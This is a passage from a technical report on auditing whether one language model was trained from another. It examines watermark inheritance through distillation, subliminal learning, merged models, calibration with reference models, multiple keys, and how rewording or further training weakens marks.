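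Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other developers had built from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. They used 100,000 tokens of queries for each Pythia descendant and 5 million for each OLMo descendant. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The clearest failures were small Pythia models that had become much worse at predicting their original training data. The test also found that one Pythia model widely used in research appears to have been trained on a different version of the dataset from the one in its documentation, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

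The test works best with token probabilities, but an auditor can estimate them from the tokens a model returns. The owner needs a record of the training order, and an outside auditor needs at least part of it. Companies may not want to disclose that record, but the order of harmless data, such as the Wikipedia articles, might be enough.

A low p-value here shows that the suspect model depends on the owner's training run. A student trained on text from the owner's model also depends on that run, so the result does not quite prove that someone copied weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues could detect the training order in a model's text alone, but only faintly. In one test on an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens of text and 0.025 with twice as many. A distilled student would probably inherit much less of this signal than a fine-tuned copy, but their main experiments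 did not include a distilled student.

### Why weight marks rarely pass through text

Many different sets of weights can produce the same text, so a student trained on a teacher's answers learns to write like the teacher without acquiring the teacher's weights. LineageMark's key selects particular weights, and a student with its own random start would have the right sums there only by chance. Matching hidden units fails for the same reason.

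There is an exception when the student and teacher started from the same weights. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than it had before fine-tuning. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student had different starting models.

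A simplified calculation shows why the shared start matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change d. For any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce its squared error against the teacher's outputs, its weights change by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The inner product of the two changes is

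d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²

This can't be negative, so the step moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards nor away from it, whatever the inputs are about. A student with unrelated weights responds to training through a different J, so the calculation doesn't apply. Even with the same starting weights, the calculation covers only a small step towards the teacher's full outputs, and it doesn't guarantee that a trait will become noticeable.

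In practice the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A setting called the rank controls the number of added weights. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect weakened when the rank was too low or too high, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

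The effect also depended on the instructions placed before the question. In one test, a Qwen student trained under its usual instruction, which begins "You are Qwen", mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers, compared with 9 per cent before training. Without the instruction, the figure was 13 per cent. When the researchers trained and tested the same model under an instruction that called it ChatGPT, the figure was up to 98 per cent. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had seen a more consistent effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

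A trait that passed through unrelated numbers would be evidence that the student was trained on the teacher's text and shared its starting model, because the transfer would need both. A missing trait would be very weak evidence against either. Subliminal learning also makes a weight mark harder to interpret. Suppose a company releases a base model, then builds a private teacher from it and marks the teacher's weights. If a competitor trains the public base model on the teacher's answers, the student's weights may move slightly towards the teacher's, and perhaps towards its mark. A faint mark would therefore not prove that the competitor had stolen the teacher's weights. The tests of LineageMark and SEAL described above do not cover this case.

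The company could reduce the ambiguity by marking the base model with one key before release and the teacher with another. A copy of the teacher should contain both marks at nearly full strength. A student built from the public base should contain the base model's mark and at most a trace of the teacher's. The output mark would provide separate evidence that the student had learned from the teacher's text. If the student started from unrelated weights, Zhu and colleagues' test should detect this, and the auditor could then rule out subliminal learning.

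### Merged models and borrowed layers

A merged model resembles half-labelled DNA, but when a developer averages two models, every weight becomes a mixture of both, as in the dispersive hypothesis. A test can therefore estimate the proportion inherited from each model, but it can't locate a separate inherited part.

A mark like LineageMark's could in principle give that proportion, because its sums blend in the same way as the weights. If a merged model takes a share a of its weights from marked model A and the rest from unmarked model B, each of its sums is

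z = a·z_A + (1 − a)·z_B

An auditor who knows both parents' sums can solve this for a:

a = (z − z_B)/(z_A − z_B)

This is the same calculation as reading a DNA band's position between the heavy and light references. For example, if a bit's sum is 0.5 in A and −0.1 in B, a sum of 0.2 in the merged model means half the weights came from A. Later fine-tuning would blur the result, so the auditor would have to average over many bits. *modelDNA* has already recovered such proportions without a planted mark. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test also detected models made by averaging several fine-tuned versions of one base model, but it identified only the common base, not each version's share.

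An auditor can find whole layers that a developer has reused from another model. Zhu and colleagues' second test can compare every layer of one model with every layer of another. With it, they found that the embedding layer (which converts tokens into numbers) and parts of some other layers in StripedHyena-Nous-7B probably came from Mistral-7B, although the two models have different designs.

They also applied it to Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta made by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model has 32 layers and the smaller has 28, which gives 896 possible pairs of layers. At their threshold of 10⁻⁴, chance would produce a false match in about one of every eleven such sets of 896 pairs. The test identified which of the larger model's layers Meta had probably used for the smaller one. It also matched individual hidden units in the first layer, where Meta had reduced 14,336 units to 8,192. The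 units Meta kept came from all over the original layer rather than a single block.

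## Can the strength of a mark show how much was inherited, or over how many generations?

In Meselson and Stahl's culture, the average share of heavy nitrogen halved every generation. A watermark's excess of green tokens also shrinks as it passes to a student model, more so when marked text makes up less of the student's training data. It should usually shrink again when someone trains a new model on the student's answers. But the test measures only an average, so even an auditor who knew exactly how the mark dilutes could not tell whether a weak mark came from a small share of marked text or from an extra generation of training.

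### How much text a diluted mark needs

Suppose an auditor scores N tokens, and each is green with probability γ if the suspect model had no contact with the mark. The number of green tokens then averages γN, with a standard deviation of √(Nγ(1 − γ)). A suspect with a green rate of γ + ε produces εN more green tokens than that. In standard deviations, the surplus is

z = ε√N / √(γ(1 − γ))

A p-value of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a z-score of about 4.26. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, the auditor has to score about 3.4/ε² tokens to detect an excess of ε. The table starts from a student with an excess of one percentage point and assumes that each later model keeps half of the previous model's excess.

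| Model | Excess | Scored tokens for p = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Student of the marked teacher | 1 point | 34,000 |
| Student of that student | 0.5 points | 136,000 |
| Third in the chain | 0.25 points | 546,000 |
| Fourth in the chain | 0.125 points | 2.2 million |

If each model keeps a fraction r of the excess, every generation multiplies the amount of text required by 1/r², which is about 1.2 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.1.

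Training doesn't fix r at one half, because a student can write any amount of text with its inherited preferences and so has no fixed stock of the mark to divide. r can even exceed one. Suppose a student has learned to choose a green word over an equally good red one 55 per cent of the time. If its developer generates new training text at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds between tokens, the green word appears about 60 per cent of the time, and the excess over an even split doubles from 5 to 10 percentage points. In a similar result with planted habits, one student asked follow-up questions almost twice as often as its teacher.

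As a reasonable first approximation, the strength of the inherited mark is proportional to the share of training text that carried it. With open access to the model and no record of the training answers, Sander and colleagues obtained p-values of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ when 5 per cent of the training text was marked and about 10⁻¹⁵ when 10 per cent was. These correspond to z-scores of about 4.5 and 7.9, so doubling the marked share somewhat less than doubled the excess.

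The formula also assumes that every scored token is an independent test of the key, which repeats are not. Failing to discard repeats properly can produce a strong false positive. When Sander and colleagues tested a student that had seen no marked text, using text-only access, their average p-value was 0.42 with repeats properly discarded and below 10⁻³⁰ without.

In a small experiment with models that write DNA sequences, Yang and colleagues found that a marked student's z grew with the square root of the number of sequences, while unmarked models stayed near zero. But the mark used a window of one token and a vocabulary of 4,096, so there were only 4,096 green lists, and the 200 sequences would have used most of them many times. The steady growth shows that the student's preferences are stable, but it doesn't provide new evidence about the key.

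Discarding repeats sets a ceiling on the evidence. A student has learned preferences only for the windows in its marked training text. Let W be the number of distinct combinations of window and next token that reflect those preferences. Once the auditor has scored them all, further tokens add only noise, and

z = εW / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

Doubling N beyond this point lowers z by about 30 per cent. In practice the change is gradual, because common windows appear first. Sander and colleagues saw their p-values level off as they scored more tokens, and *Watermark Basins* lists larger amounts of text among the conditions in which the token-counting test performs badly.

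The right-hand column of the table is therefore also the number of distinct, learned combinations the auditor has to find. Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 predictions in their main open-access results. With that many combinations, the smallest excess that reaches 10⁻⁵ is about 0.4 points, so the test could detect the first two models in the table but not the third. With text-only access, Sander and colleagues collected 1.5 million tokens to get 600,000 they could score. At that rate, the fourth model would take 5.5 million tokens, and the share that could be scored would fall as new windows became scarcer.

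### The same share can leave very different marks

Sander and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of one model on the same fully marked text with different settings, then scored 10,000 predictions from each. The settings included the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. Some copies had all their weights trained, while others used Q-LoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the original weights at reduced precision and trains only the added ones. The last column uses the formula above to convert their p-values into an approximate excess.

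| Training | Average p-value | Implied excess |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 10⁻³² | 5 points |
| One pass through the text instead of three | 10⁻²¹ | 4 points |
| Learning rate 5 times as high | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 6.5 points |
| Learning rate 10 times as high | 10⁻⁵⁸ | 7 points |
| Q-LoRA | 10⁻¹¹ | 3 points |

All five students had a marked share of 100 per cent. A fourth pass through the text added little, and a student with 13 billion weights scored almost the same as one with 7 billion.

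These differences are large enough to mask the effect of an extra generation. If the student with 7 points passed on half its excess, its own student would have 3.5, while the Q-LoRA student, a direct child of the teacher, has 3. With 10,000 predictions, each figure has a standard error of nearly half a point, so the test could not reliably separate them. More text would reduce the error but would not show which model was the grandchild.

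Marks in images behave similarly. *SERUM* (2026) describes a watermark for image generators and tests whether it passes to models trained on the marked pictures. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, detection was 52 per cent when Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained with LoRA and 77 per cent when all its weights were trained. Full training of SANA, a generator of a different design, gave 97 per cent. In *Watermark Basins*, the number of added weights also mattered much more than the length of training. After a single training pass, the gradient test caught 78 per cent of students with a window of three.

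The measured strength of a mark also depends on the text the auditor chooses. Sander and colleagues took a student with a marked share of 5 per cent and varied how much of their test text it had trained on. The p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when the overlap was 0.1 per cent, 10⁻¹⁶ when it was 5 per cent and below 10⁻³⁰ when it was 10 per cent. In another test, they trained a student on marked English text and prompted it in five languages. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English and ranged from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² in the other four. Each test used a single student, so these differences in p-value don't reflect differences in ancestry.

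### Calibrating with reference models

To get references like Meselson and Stahl's, an auditor would have to train models on known proportions of marked text. If g is the suspect's green rate, g₀ the rate of a reference trained on no marked text and g₁ that of a reference trained on nothing else, proportional transfer gives a marked share of

s = (g − g₀) / (g₁ − g₀)

Several references at intermediate shares would show whether the relationship really is a straight line.

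The auditor should calibrate the green rate and not the p-value, because the p-value is not proportional to the share of marked data. Xu and colleagues calculate the p-value as exp(−2n(g − γ)²), so if the excess, g − γ, is proportional to the share, halving the share divides the logarithm of the p-value by four. With the same number of test positions, a mark that gives a p-value of 10⁻⁸ in fully marked data would give 10⁻² at half the share and 0.3 at a quarter. This helps explain why the evidence in their mixed training sets became so weak at low shares.

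The gradient test in *Watermark Basins* can't be calibrated this way across suspects, because the size of its score depends on the suspect, the prompts and the probe model. The test therefore uses only the real key's rank among the decoys, so a key that ranks first gets the same p-value however far its score is above theirs.

Reference models are valid only if their training resembles the suspect's. The auditor needs to know which base model the developer started from, whether the developer trained all the weights or a small added set, the learning rate and the number of passes. If a suspect has an excess of 3 points, the figures in the last table imply that its marked share would be 100 per cent when judged against a reference trained with Q-LoRA, 60 per cent against a fully fine-tuned one, and about 43 per cent against one fully fine-tuned at the highest learning rate. An auditor who does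 not know the settings can report only a range from about 43 to 100 per cent, and that range assumes that the suspect learned directly from the teacher.

The reference also needs the right amount of marked text, not just the right proportion, and its unmarked text should come from a similar source. In the earlier comparison of human and machine-written text, changing the source of the unmarked 90 per cent moved the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³². The selection of marked examples could also matter. For its distillation test, *TextSeal* removed problems that the student could already solve, so that the student would learn something new from each remaining solution. A reference trained on an unfiltered set might absorb the mark differently.

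*GenoTrace* (Yang and Liu, 2026) provides some evidence on how the amount of training text affects the mark's strength. Yang and Liu put a green-list watermark on a model that writes DNA sequences and trained smaller models on its output. With 500 training sequences from a teacher of 4 billion weights, a student of 100 million weights had an average z of 6.05 per generated sequence, and a student of 500 million had 3.74. Giving the smaller student 2,000 sequences instead raised its score to 8.53.

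In their main experiment, they replaced a quarter of the 2,000 marked sequences with real bacterial DNA, leaving 75 per cent marked. Three training runs with the ordinary green-list mark gave average scores of 3.53, 3.96 and 4.47. An auditor who calibrated on the middle run would estimate the marked share of the other two at 67 and 85 per cent. This variation remains even when the recipe matches exactly, and it is several times the 2 per cent error that Meselson and Stahl estimated for their bands. Three runs are too few to measure the variation well.

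The test also needs a reference with no marked text. When Yang and Liu repeated the experiment with sequences from five organisms, between 7.5 and 10.7 per cent of the sequences from unmarked students crossed a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent. Without the unmarked students for comparison, an auditor would have mistaken part of this background for inheritance.

Calibration is therefore hard to use on an uncooperative developer. An auditor who knows the base model, the training settings and the composition of the data can usually see the training records too, and could look for the teacher's answers there. Calibration is more useful for checking a specific claim. If a developer discloses its recipe and says that 5 per cent of its training text came from the teacher, the auditor can train several reference models with that share and check whether the suspect's green rate falls within the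 range of theirs.

### Using several keys

Meselson and Stahl's bands were easy to interpret partly because they were distinct. An owner could get similarly distinct results by changing the watermark key every quarter, or with every release of the teacher, and testing a suspect model for each key separately. The result would be a list of which keys are present. Green lists drawn from different keys are independent, so text marked with the spring key should not raise the score for the summer key.

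A model that shows a particular key must have trained on text written after the owner started using that key, whatever its developer claims. The key therefore gives an earliest date for that training. It does not give a latest date, because developers can store text for years before training on it. If the owner changes the key with each release, the keys also show which versions of the teacher the developer copied from.

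Changing keys makes each one harder to detect, because each marks only part of the text. Suppose a single key would give a student an excess of 5 points. The auditor would then need about 1,400 scored tokens to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁵. If the developer collected the text evenly over a year, four quarterly keys would leave an excess of 1.25 points each and require about 22,000 tokens. Twelve monthly keys would leave 0.4 points each and require about 196,000, close to the 225,000 that Sander and colleagues scored. If only half the student's data came from the teacher, 225,000 tokens would be too few for monthly keys. The auditor also has to allow for testing more keys, but this matters much less. At a threshold of 10⁻⁵ for each of twelve keys, the chance of any false match is at most about 1 in 8,000.

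Using several keys might also solve part of the calibration problem. The learning rate and training method affect every mark in a student, so their effects should largely cancel out when the auditor compares two marks in the same model. An excess of 2 points for the spring key and 1 point for the summer key would suggest that the student saw about twice as much spring text, even if nobody knows how it was trained. The comparison would fail if the developer trained on the two batches at different stages, or if one batch covered subjects that allow more varied wording.

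No published experiment seems to have trained a student on text whose key changed by period or release and then recovered the periods. The closest is a test by Sander and colleagues of a multi-bit watermark, which writes a short message into the text instead of merely being present or absent. The scheme, designed by KiYoon Yoo and colleagues, works as follows:

1. It splits the message into pairs of bits, so that each position in the message has one of four values.
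2. For every token the teacher writes, the key and the window select one position in the message and divide the vocabulary into four sets.
3. The software favours the set that corresponds to the value at that position.
4. To read the message, the auditor finds which of the four sets the text favours at each position.

Sander and colleagues tried to read messages of 8, 16 and 32 bits from a student's text, using their record of the training answers. They recovered more bits correctly as the marked share rose and fewer as the message got longer. Both results are consistent with dilution. A 32-bit message has 16 positions and an 8-bit message has four, so each position in the longer message gets a quarter as many tokens. Sander and colleagues suggest that the message could identify the version of the teacher or the user who collected the text.

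Unlike separate keys, a message can be misread if a student learned from two versions of the teacher. Both messages are then present at once, and the auditor may read some positions from one and some from the other. The result could be a message that the owner never used, or one that belongs to an innocent customer. The owner could reduce this risk by using only a few messages that differ in most positions.

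Even a single key can give some information about which subject was copied. *Watermark Basins* tested 100 students, all trained on one collection of mathematics problems, with prompts from five sources. With a window of one and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the gradient test detected all of the students with prompts from the same collection, 74 per cent with another set of competition problems, 14 per cent with school mathematics problems, and very few with programming or chat prompts. A positive result therefore points to the subject that the developer copied. The token-counting test is less useful for this, because it detected more students with programming tasks than with school mathematics.

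Using multiple keys is better established for marks in weights. In addition to the chains of four marks described earlier, Zhang and colleagues put the marks of 12 contributors into one model and read all of them without error. If a wrong key passes with probability P, the chance of a false match when testing C keys is at most C × P. For 12 keys, this limit is about 4 per cent at Zhang and colleagues' lenient threshold of 24 matching bits out of 32, and about one in 65,000 at 29 matching bits.

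### Students of students

No published experiment seems to have followed a text watermark from a language model to its student and then to that student's student. The most direct evidence comes from the DNA models, where Yang and Liu fine-tuned a teacher on marked sequences and then trained a student from that teacher. The student's sequences had an average z of 8.43, and 95.3 per cent of them crossed the detection threshold. When the teacher had not learned from marked sequences, the average z was 0.38, and 9.8 per cent crossed the threshold.

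The mark can therefore be present after a second stage of training, but the result does not show how much each stage preserves. The average of 8.43 is more than twice the 3.99 that direct students of a marked teacher reached in the main experiment, which, taken literally, means the mark grew stronger further from the original teacher. If the intermediate teacher's sampling software was also adding the mark, that would explain the high score, and the experiment would be weaker evidence of inheritance over two generations. Yang and Liu decline to calculate a rate of inheritance, noting that the ratio of a student's excess to its teacher's need not lie between 0 and 1 and becomes unstable when the teacher's excess is small, as it would be late in a chain.

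A developer who switches to a base model with different tokens could also erase a mark that several earlier generations had preserved, because the green lists depend on the exact tokens. In the same study, students built on HyenaDNA, which divides DNA into different tokens, had average scores below 1. The problem is probably less severe for ordinary text, where different models often treat the same common words as single tokens, and marks have passed between Qwen and Llama models.

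Sablayrolles and colleagues passed an image mark on to a second network, but the result is only partly comparable, because that network learned from the first one's full output probabilities, which carry far more information than sampled text.

The keys found in a model might show how many generations a mark has passed through, even if the mark's strength cannot. Suppose company A marks its answers, company B trains on them and marks its own answers with a different key, and company C trains on B's. C's model should show B's key clearly and A's key faintly, if at all. The same pattern would appear if C had trained on a lot of B's text and, directly, on a little of A's. Testing B's model for A's key would help, because if the key is absent there, C must have got it some other way. If the key is present, both histories remain possible.

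With weight marks, the pattern is clearer because each mark stays close to full strength. An auditor still can't tell from a single model the order in which contributors added their marks. But if one released model carries marks 1 and 2, and another carries 1, 2 and 3, the second was probably built from the first or from a close relative of it. An auditor with several models from the same family could put them in order by comparing their sets of marks. The sequence would miss any company that fine-tuned the model without adding a mark.

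## What can an auditor conclude when marks may have been removed?

Meselson and Stahl could conclude from a light band that the cells had made that DNA entirely after the switch, because nitrogen does not wash out of an intact strand. An auditor who finds no mark in a model can't conclude that the developer never used the teacher's answers. The test would give the same result if the mark had passed to the student too weakly to measure, if the auditor had tested the model on the wrong kind of text, or if the developer had removed the mark, intentionally or not.

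### Further training

Developers often train a student further after it has learned from a teacher, which can weaken a green-list mark. Sander and colleagues tested this by taking a student with a marked share of 10 per cent and fine-tuning it again on conversations written by people. With open access and no record of the training answers, the average p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The mark weakened less than this change suggests, because the surplus of green tokens fell only from about 7.9 to 5.6 standard deviations. If the number of scored predictions was the same, the student kept about 70 per cent of its surplus.

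That mark was still easy to detect. For a student that started with half the excess, the p-value would have risen from about 0.00004 to about 0.0025, which is weak grounds for an accusation.

*Watermark Basins* reports larger losses in detection with text-only access. The researchers gave students of a marked mathematics teacher further training on unmarked material. Some students learned from worked solutions in programming and science, and others from mathematics problems in eight languages. A third group had reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training favours the answers that score well. The table shows the percentage of students detected at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The first row shows comparable students with no further training.

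| Later training | Gradient test, window of 1 | Gradient test, window of 3 | Token count, window of 1 | Token count, window of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 72 | 23 |
| Programming and science | 3 | 6 | 39 | 7 |
| Multilingual mathematics | 33 | 21 | 63 | 15 |
| Reinforcement learning, three tasks | 100 | 100 | 57–71 | 0–10 |

After students were trained further on programming and science, the gradient test did no better than chance. The older token count, with a window of one, still detected 39 per cent of the same students. An auditor who suspects further training should therefore run both tests and halve the p-value threshold for each.

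The extra training raised the students' average accuracy on school mathematics by between 1 and 7 percentage points, although the programming and science material lowered their accuracy on a harder set of problems by 1 to 4 points. A developer who was only trying to improve the model could easily remove the mark this way.

Reinforcement learning does not appear to damage the mark in this table, but the researchers used very little of it. It moved the students' weights roughly 10 to 100 times less than the other training did, and each group contained only 10 or 20 students. A developer who used much more might get a different result. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that defences which look effective straight after distillation can fail after reinforcement learning. However, they tested defences meant to stop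 a student from learning, and did not test marks.

*Watermark Basins* argues that further training hides the mark in the student's text without removing it from the weights. With open access, Sander and colleagues' reading test still detected at least 92 per cent of the retrained students, at the same false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. However, this test used the exact solutions the students had learned from, and the paper acknowledges in an appendix that the result shows the students still remembered those solutions, not that the watermark survived. On other prompts, detection fell by 41 to 87 percentage points. The paper also reports that further training moved the weights almost at right angles to the direction associated with the mark. This is weak evidence, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions.

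Compression is a less effective way to remove a mark. Storing each weight in 8 bits, or setting the smallest 10 per cent of the weights to zero, lowered the gradient test's detection rate by at most about three percentage points. Harsher compression stopped more of the tests from detecting the mark, but it cut the student models' accuracy on school mathematics from 71 per cent to between 29 and 61 per cent.

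### The wrong test text

An auditor can miss a mark that is still there by testing the model on text unlike its training data. Sander and colleagues' student of marked English text, for example, showed a much fainter mark in four other languages. An auditor may not know which language the developer collected. Sander and colleagues suggest testing several and pooling the results with Fisher's method, which combines m independent p-values into

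X = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

If the model had no contact with the mark, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which gives a single p-value for the whole set. For the five languages it was below 10⁻⁵⁰, but English alone would have given that result. Leaving English out and treating the average for each of the other four languages as one test result gives a pooled p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Four fairly weak signals can therefore add up to very strong evidence, as long as the auditor discards any combination of window and token that recurs across languages.

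Pooling p-values works badly when the mark shows up in only one place. Suppose an auditor tests ten languages and gets a p-value of 0.001 in one and 0.5 in each of the others. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of about 0.16, because the nine uninformative tests weaken the one strong result. Taking the smallest p-value and multiplying it by the number of tests gives 0.01. The auditor has to choose the method before seeing the results, because picking the better one afterwards would make false alarms more likely.

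The earlier tests with programming and chat prompts showed that the subject matters as much as the language. *Watermark Basins* concludes that a low score outside the copied subject means "nothing was found there, not that the model is clean".

The instruction placed before each problem can also affect detection. In most of the experiments, the researchers tested students with the instruction used in their training, which an outside auditor would not normally know. With a window of three and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the gradient test detected 88 per cent of students under that instruction and 45 per cent in a comparable test with a neutral one.

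The token count can also fail to detect a mark when it is run on too much text. Its detection rate peaked within about half a million tokens and then fell. The gradient test did not have this problem.

Yang and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a planted habit, such as ending answers with a question, might fade when the auditor rewords the prompts. The habit may be fragile in the teacher too, or the student may have learned a more fragile version of it. If rewording leaves the teacher with 80 per cent of its habit and the student with 60 per cent, the ratio is 0.75, meaning the student kept three quarters of what the teacher's loss alone would predict. An owner can measure the teacher's loss before an audit and avoid habits that depend too heavily on a prompt's wording.

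### Rewriting the teacher's answers

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice between words that would work about equally well. A developer who has the teacher's answers reworded before training on them can remove this pattern while keeping the steps, which provide most of a worked solution's value.

*Watermark Basins* tested this at three strengths of rewording, with 20 students for each strength and window length. After light rewording, the gradient test still detected 90 to 100 per cent of the students at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and the token count detected 10 to 47 per cent. After heavier rewording, the gradient test detected at most 33 per cent and the token count at most 15 per cent.

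Students trained on the reworded text solved more than 77 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 68 to 69 per cent for students trained on the original wording. A developer could therefore hide the mark and still end up with a better student. The model that did the rewording may have contributed something of its own, so these figures don't show that the teacher's knowledge passed intact.

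Some of the mark remained after moderate rewording. An auditor with open access and the reworded text could detect 87 to 100 per cent of the students, again at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. With only the teacher's original answers, which are all an owner would normally have, the figure was 53 to 55 per cent. The higher figure has little practical use, because an auditor who had the developer's reworded copies of the teacher's answers would hardly need a watermark test. After the heaviest rewording, detection fell to 33 to 55 per cent even with the reworded text.

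### Tying the mark to what makes the data valuable

A mark would be safer if it were part of what makes the teacher's answers worth copying, because a developer who removed it would also lose some of the capability. Ordinary watermarks do not work this way, since the students in *TextSeal* learned about as much without the mark as with it. Xu and colleagues' fingerprint is tied to how students learn rather than to what makes an answer correct.

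*Watermark Basins* comes closest to claiming such a tie for text watermarks. Most of the students that the gradient test missed had failed to learn the mathematics, so the researchers infer that a developer can evade detection only by giving up the capability. Their later experiments contradict this, since both rewording and further training produced students that were good at mathematics and hard to detect. Even without either treatment, students built on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87 per cent of the school problems, yet the test caught only 24 per cent of these students with a window of three and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

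In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) marked an image classifier by hiding the same secret message in its class scores and its features, the quantities that a student is trained to match. The message is in the average scores for each class and in the averages of products of pairs of features, taken over a fixed set of pictures. A student that copies either output well should also copy its averages.

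They trained teachers and students from ten random starts. Each mark appeared in every student that imitated the output carrying it, and stayed at chance in the others. The combined marks lowered the teacher's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The loss was larger, at 4.4 points, when the students' features were used to classify pictures by their nearest neighbours.

The experiments by Karim and colleagues are good evidence that students inherit the marks, but much weaker evidence that removing the marks reduces capability. The standard removal treatments they tried stripped the mark from the scores and lowered accuracy. But unmarked models also lost accuracy under the same treatments, so the loss came at least partly from the treatment itself. To show that losing the mark reduces accuracy, an experiment would have to find that marked models lose more than unmarked ones. Karim and colleagues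 also acknowledge that some changes to the features defeat their test while leaving the features just as useful, and that a student's usefulness does not guarantee that the mark has survived. Their students also had access to the teacher's full scores or features, whereas a developer copying a chatbot usually has only its text.

A language model's problem-solving strategies might offer something similar. In *Radioactive Feedback*, the secret preferences included choices between ways of solving a problem, such as geometry with or without coordinates. These preferences survived ordinary further training better than surface conventions such as formatting, but deliberate removal shrank them to a few percentage points. This is unsurprising, because the researchers chose pairs of methods that both work, so a student model can switch from one to the other and still get the right answer.

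The same difficulty affects any mark designed to be harmless. If the teacher could have given an equally good answer without the mark, an equally good student without the mark is also possible. The owner has to hope that a developer without the key can't easily produce one. None of these experiments shows that removing a mark from a language model reduces its skill more than the same treatment reduces an unmarked model's.

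### What a negative report should contain

A result of "no mark found" is informative only if the auditor also says what the test could have found. The most useful figure is the minimum detectable share, which is the smallest marked share that the test would have caught with a stated probability, called the test's power.

For a count of green tokens, the auditor can calculate the smallest detectable excess in advance:

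ε_min = (z_α + z_β) √(γ(1 − γ)/N)

N and γ are as before, z_α is the z-score required to report a mark, and z_β allows for chance variation in the measured excess. Without z_β, a student whose true excess was exactly at the threshold would be missed half the time. A power of 90 per cent requires a z_β of 1.28. At that power, with 225,000 predictions, a quarter of the vocabulary green and a significance threshold of 10⁻⁵, the smallest detectable excess is about 0.5 percentage points.

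Sander and colleagues' open-access results imply an excess of about 0.4 points when 5 per cent of the training text was marked and 0.7 points when 10 per cent was. The minimum detectable share is therefore about 7 per cent for a student like theirs. If the developer fine-tuned the student again, as in their experiment, the minimum rises to about 10 per cent. These figures account for chance in the scored tokens but not for differences between training runs.

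If the auditor can train many reference students, they can measure the test's power directly. Suppose an owner suspects that a competitor copied its mathematics solutions, but can see only the text that the competitor's model returns. The auditor uses the gradient test with a window of three and decides beforehand to report a mark if the p-value is 0.01 or less. The real key ranks 400th among 1,000 keys, so the p-value is 0.4 and the result is negative.

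The auditor can estimate the test's power from the earlier results in *Watermark Basins*, which come from 50 students at each marked share. That sample size leaves some uncertainty. If the test caught 46 of the 50, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its power would run from about 81 to 98 per cent.

The auditor could then report that the test found no sign of the mark in the model's mathematics, and that it would have detected about nine in ten students with a marked share of at least 75 per cent. The report should add that the test could not have detected a share of 10 per cent or less, and should list the conditions behind these figures: a student with 3 billion weights, 1,900 training solutions, a large set of added weights, the same instruction in training and testing, and no rewording or further training. If the suspect model differs in any of these, the auditor needs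 new reference students or has to say that the test's power is unknown.

How much this result should change the auditor's mind depends on what the developer is suspected of. Suppose the auditor initially thought it equally likely that the developer was innocent or had used a marked share of at least 75 per cent. The test misses about 10 per cent of such students and clears 99 per cent of innocent models. After a negative result, the probability of copying is

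0.10 / (0.10 + 0.99) ≈ 9 per cent

If the suspected share were only 10 per cent, the test would clear guilty and innocent models equally often, so a model's passing it would leave the probability of guilt at 50 per cent.

Suppose half of the developers that copy also reword the solutions or train the student further, enough to reduce detection to the false-alarm rate. The test would then miss about 55 per cent of developers that copy, and a negative result would leave the probability of copying at about 36 per cent. Collecting more text from the model would barely reduce that probability, because most of the remaining doubt is about whether the developer removed the mark.

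## When does a mark point to the wrong model or the wrong conduct?

A positive result can mislead too. An owner who finds its mark in a competitor's model will probably want to accuse the competitor of copying, but that accusation combines three claims:

1. The suspect model's output depends on the owner's key.
2. The suspect model learned from text that carried the mark.
3. Its developer deliberately distilled the teacher.

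A p-value is relevant only to the first claim, and only if the test is valid. The second requires the auditor to rule out other ways the key could have affected the output. The third depends on what the developer knew and did, and the model's text provides little evidence of either.

### How a clean model can fail the test

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, give a simple example of a valid test. The owner of a dataset draws 250 pairs of common words at random as the key, then has a language model edit the text so that the words in each pair occur together more often. The auditor collects 20,000 short texts from the suspect model and counts how many secret pairs occur together noticeably more often than in the original dataset. Suppose K of the N candidate pairs pass this threshold, including x of the d secret ones. Then

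p = Σ C(K, i) · C(N − K, d − i) / C(N, d), for i from x to d

This is the probability that a random draw of d pairs would include at least x that pass. If a tenth of all candidate pairs pass, about 25 of the 250 secret ones should pass by chance. The formula holds for any model, however repetitive its text, because it relies only on the randomness of the owner's draw. If the suspect model had no contact with the mark, its text must be independent of that draw.

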